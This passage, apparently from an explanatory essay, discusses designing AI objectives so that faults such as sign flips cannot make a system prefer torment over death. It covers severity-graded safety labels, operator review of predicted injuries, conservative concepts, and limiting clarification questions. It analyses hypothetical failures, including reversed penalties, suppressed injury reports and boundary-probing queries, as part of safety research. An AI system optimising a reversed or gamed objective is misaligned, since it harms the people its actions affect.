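With the fix that Garg and colleagues propose, a system can learn to avoid both death and torment, whether the two outcomes have separate labels or share one. Training compares each attempt's score with the group's average or with a minimum acceptable score, whichever is higher. If the minimum is 0, training with separate labels discourages both outcomes, torment more strongly than death, while training with a shared label discourages them equally.

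### Severity in safety training

The simplest safety data for language models mark each answer as safe or unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University, also grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe. This lets a developer penalise instructions for making a dangerous weapon more than a rude remark. But "severe" is still a coarse label because, like the worst level of any scale with a fixed number of levels, it covers everything beyond some point, however bad.

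OpenAI moved towards graded safety training in August 2025, when it introduced safe-completions. Earlier training had mostly taught models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. The newer method scores the answer itself, rewarding help that stays within the safety rules and giving larger penalties for more serious violations, so a model can offer general information while leaving out dangerous details. OpenAI reported that models trained this way still produced some unsafe answers, but that these were less severe than those from models trained to refuse.

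If every unsafe answer gets the same penalty, training does not push a model to make its remaining mistakes milder. Grading the penalty by severity does, but if a graded penalty were reversed, training would favour the most severe answers that the grades can distinguish.

The two aims don't have to conflict everywhere on the scale. Developers mostly want severity grades to separate the minor, moderate and severe harms that a language model might realistically cause. They could keep those grades and use a single label for every outcome at least as bad as everyone's death.

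### Letting operators judge the details

Yudkowsky's category for bad fates better than death keeps some of the detail out of the objective. Suppose a system planning a bridge predicts that one method would damage some workers' hearing and another would injure some workers' backs. It describes both injuries to its operators, who choose a method or ask for another. The objective doesn't need to rank the injuries, so it contains no ranking of them that a fault could reverse.

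This protects people only if the system detects injuries and describes them accurately. If a fault stopped the reports, the system might treat an injury as acceptable because nothing in its objective penalized the injury. Operators also have limited time. In the image study, people averaged about 53 seconds to give an overall preference between two pictures. At that rate, 1,000 choices would take nearly 15 hours, and decisions about injuries deserve more thought.

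The operators' decisions are also detailed labels. If they repeatedly accept hearing loss to avoid back injuries, their records show that they consider back injuries worse. Later training the system on those records would teach it the ranking that the separate category was meant to leave out, and the system could extend the pattern to worse outcomes. Keeping the records for human review but out of training would avoid this.

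### Conservative concepts and permitted effects

Taylor (2016) also lists conservative concepts as a research topic. These are categories that a system learns narrowly, so that unusual cases fall outside them. Suppose a medical system learns "recovered" from patients who can talk, eat and go home. A patient kept alive in agony is very unlike those examples, so a conservative learner wouldn't classify that patient as recovered. It could do this without any labelled examples of torment, which would help with the missing-example dilemma.

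The protection depends on how the designer uses the concept. Suppose the system measures how far an outcome is from its examples and gives an ordinary recovery 0.5, death 5 and torment 8. A check that allows only distances below 1 blocks both death and torment. If a fault reverses the check, the check allows both but doesn't favour either. If the designer instead subtracts the distance from the system's score, a sign flip adds the distance, which raises the score for torment most.

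Conservative concepts also rule out unfamiliar good outcomes, such as a new treatment that leaves patients healthy in an unusual way. What counts as unusual depends on the features the system has learned. If those features cover only whether people are alive and smiling, the system could classify a person forced to smile as having recovered normally.

A list of permitted effects has a related weakness, because it treats doing nothing as the safe choice. For a patient on a breathing tube, doing nothing may prolong a condition that most patients in the Philadelphia survey rated as equal to or worse than death. The list protects against new harms that nobody approved, but somebody still has to decide when an existing harm justifies acting.

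### Keeping detail about the task

A designer can also have the system act on an outcome's class instead of its log-odds, which keeps death and torment tied after a sign flip. The tool experiment shows the drawback of doing this everywhere, since all-or-nothing rewards made models learn less.

But the partial credit in that experiment measured only how well a model did its task. A system could get a detailed score from 0 to 1 for the quality of a bridge and a fixed penalty of -10 for anything "dead or worse". Training would then teach it a great deal about building bridges but not which catastrophe was worse. A sign flip would still be catastrophic, but death and torment would stay tied. The system would also still swap a risk of death for a slightly smaller risk of torment, as in plan B.

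### Asking about ambiguous cases

A system that asks its operators about unclear cases can correct mistakes that a fixed set of labels would miss. To keep death and worse outcomes under one label, it should ask only which category an outcome belongs to, such as "Does this count as dead or worse?" If it asks "Which of these is worse?" about death and torment, the answer could lead it to rank them differently.

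Even questions about categories can reveal too much. A learner gets the most information from cases near a boundary, so it has a reason to ask about outcomes with slightly more pain or slightly fewer survivors. The answers would show how much suffering people consider as bad as a given number of deaths. In the earlier example with a straight-line trend, that comparison was enough to rank torment below death.

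Operators could also give different answers to the same question. The three-country study found that adding information about a patient's remaining life and support at least doubled the share of health states that people valued as worse than dead. If a system kept asking until it found an exact boundary, that boundary might depend mostly on how it had worded its questions. Designers could limit this by having the system use each answer only for the decision at hand and report disputed cases to the operators instead of trying to settle the boundary.
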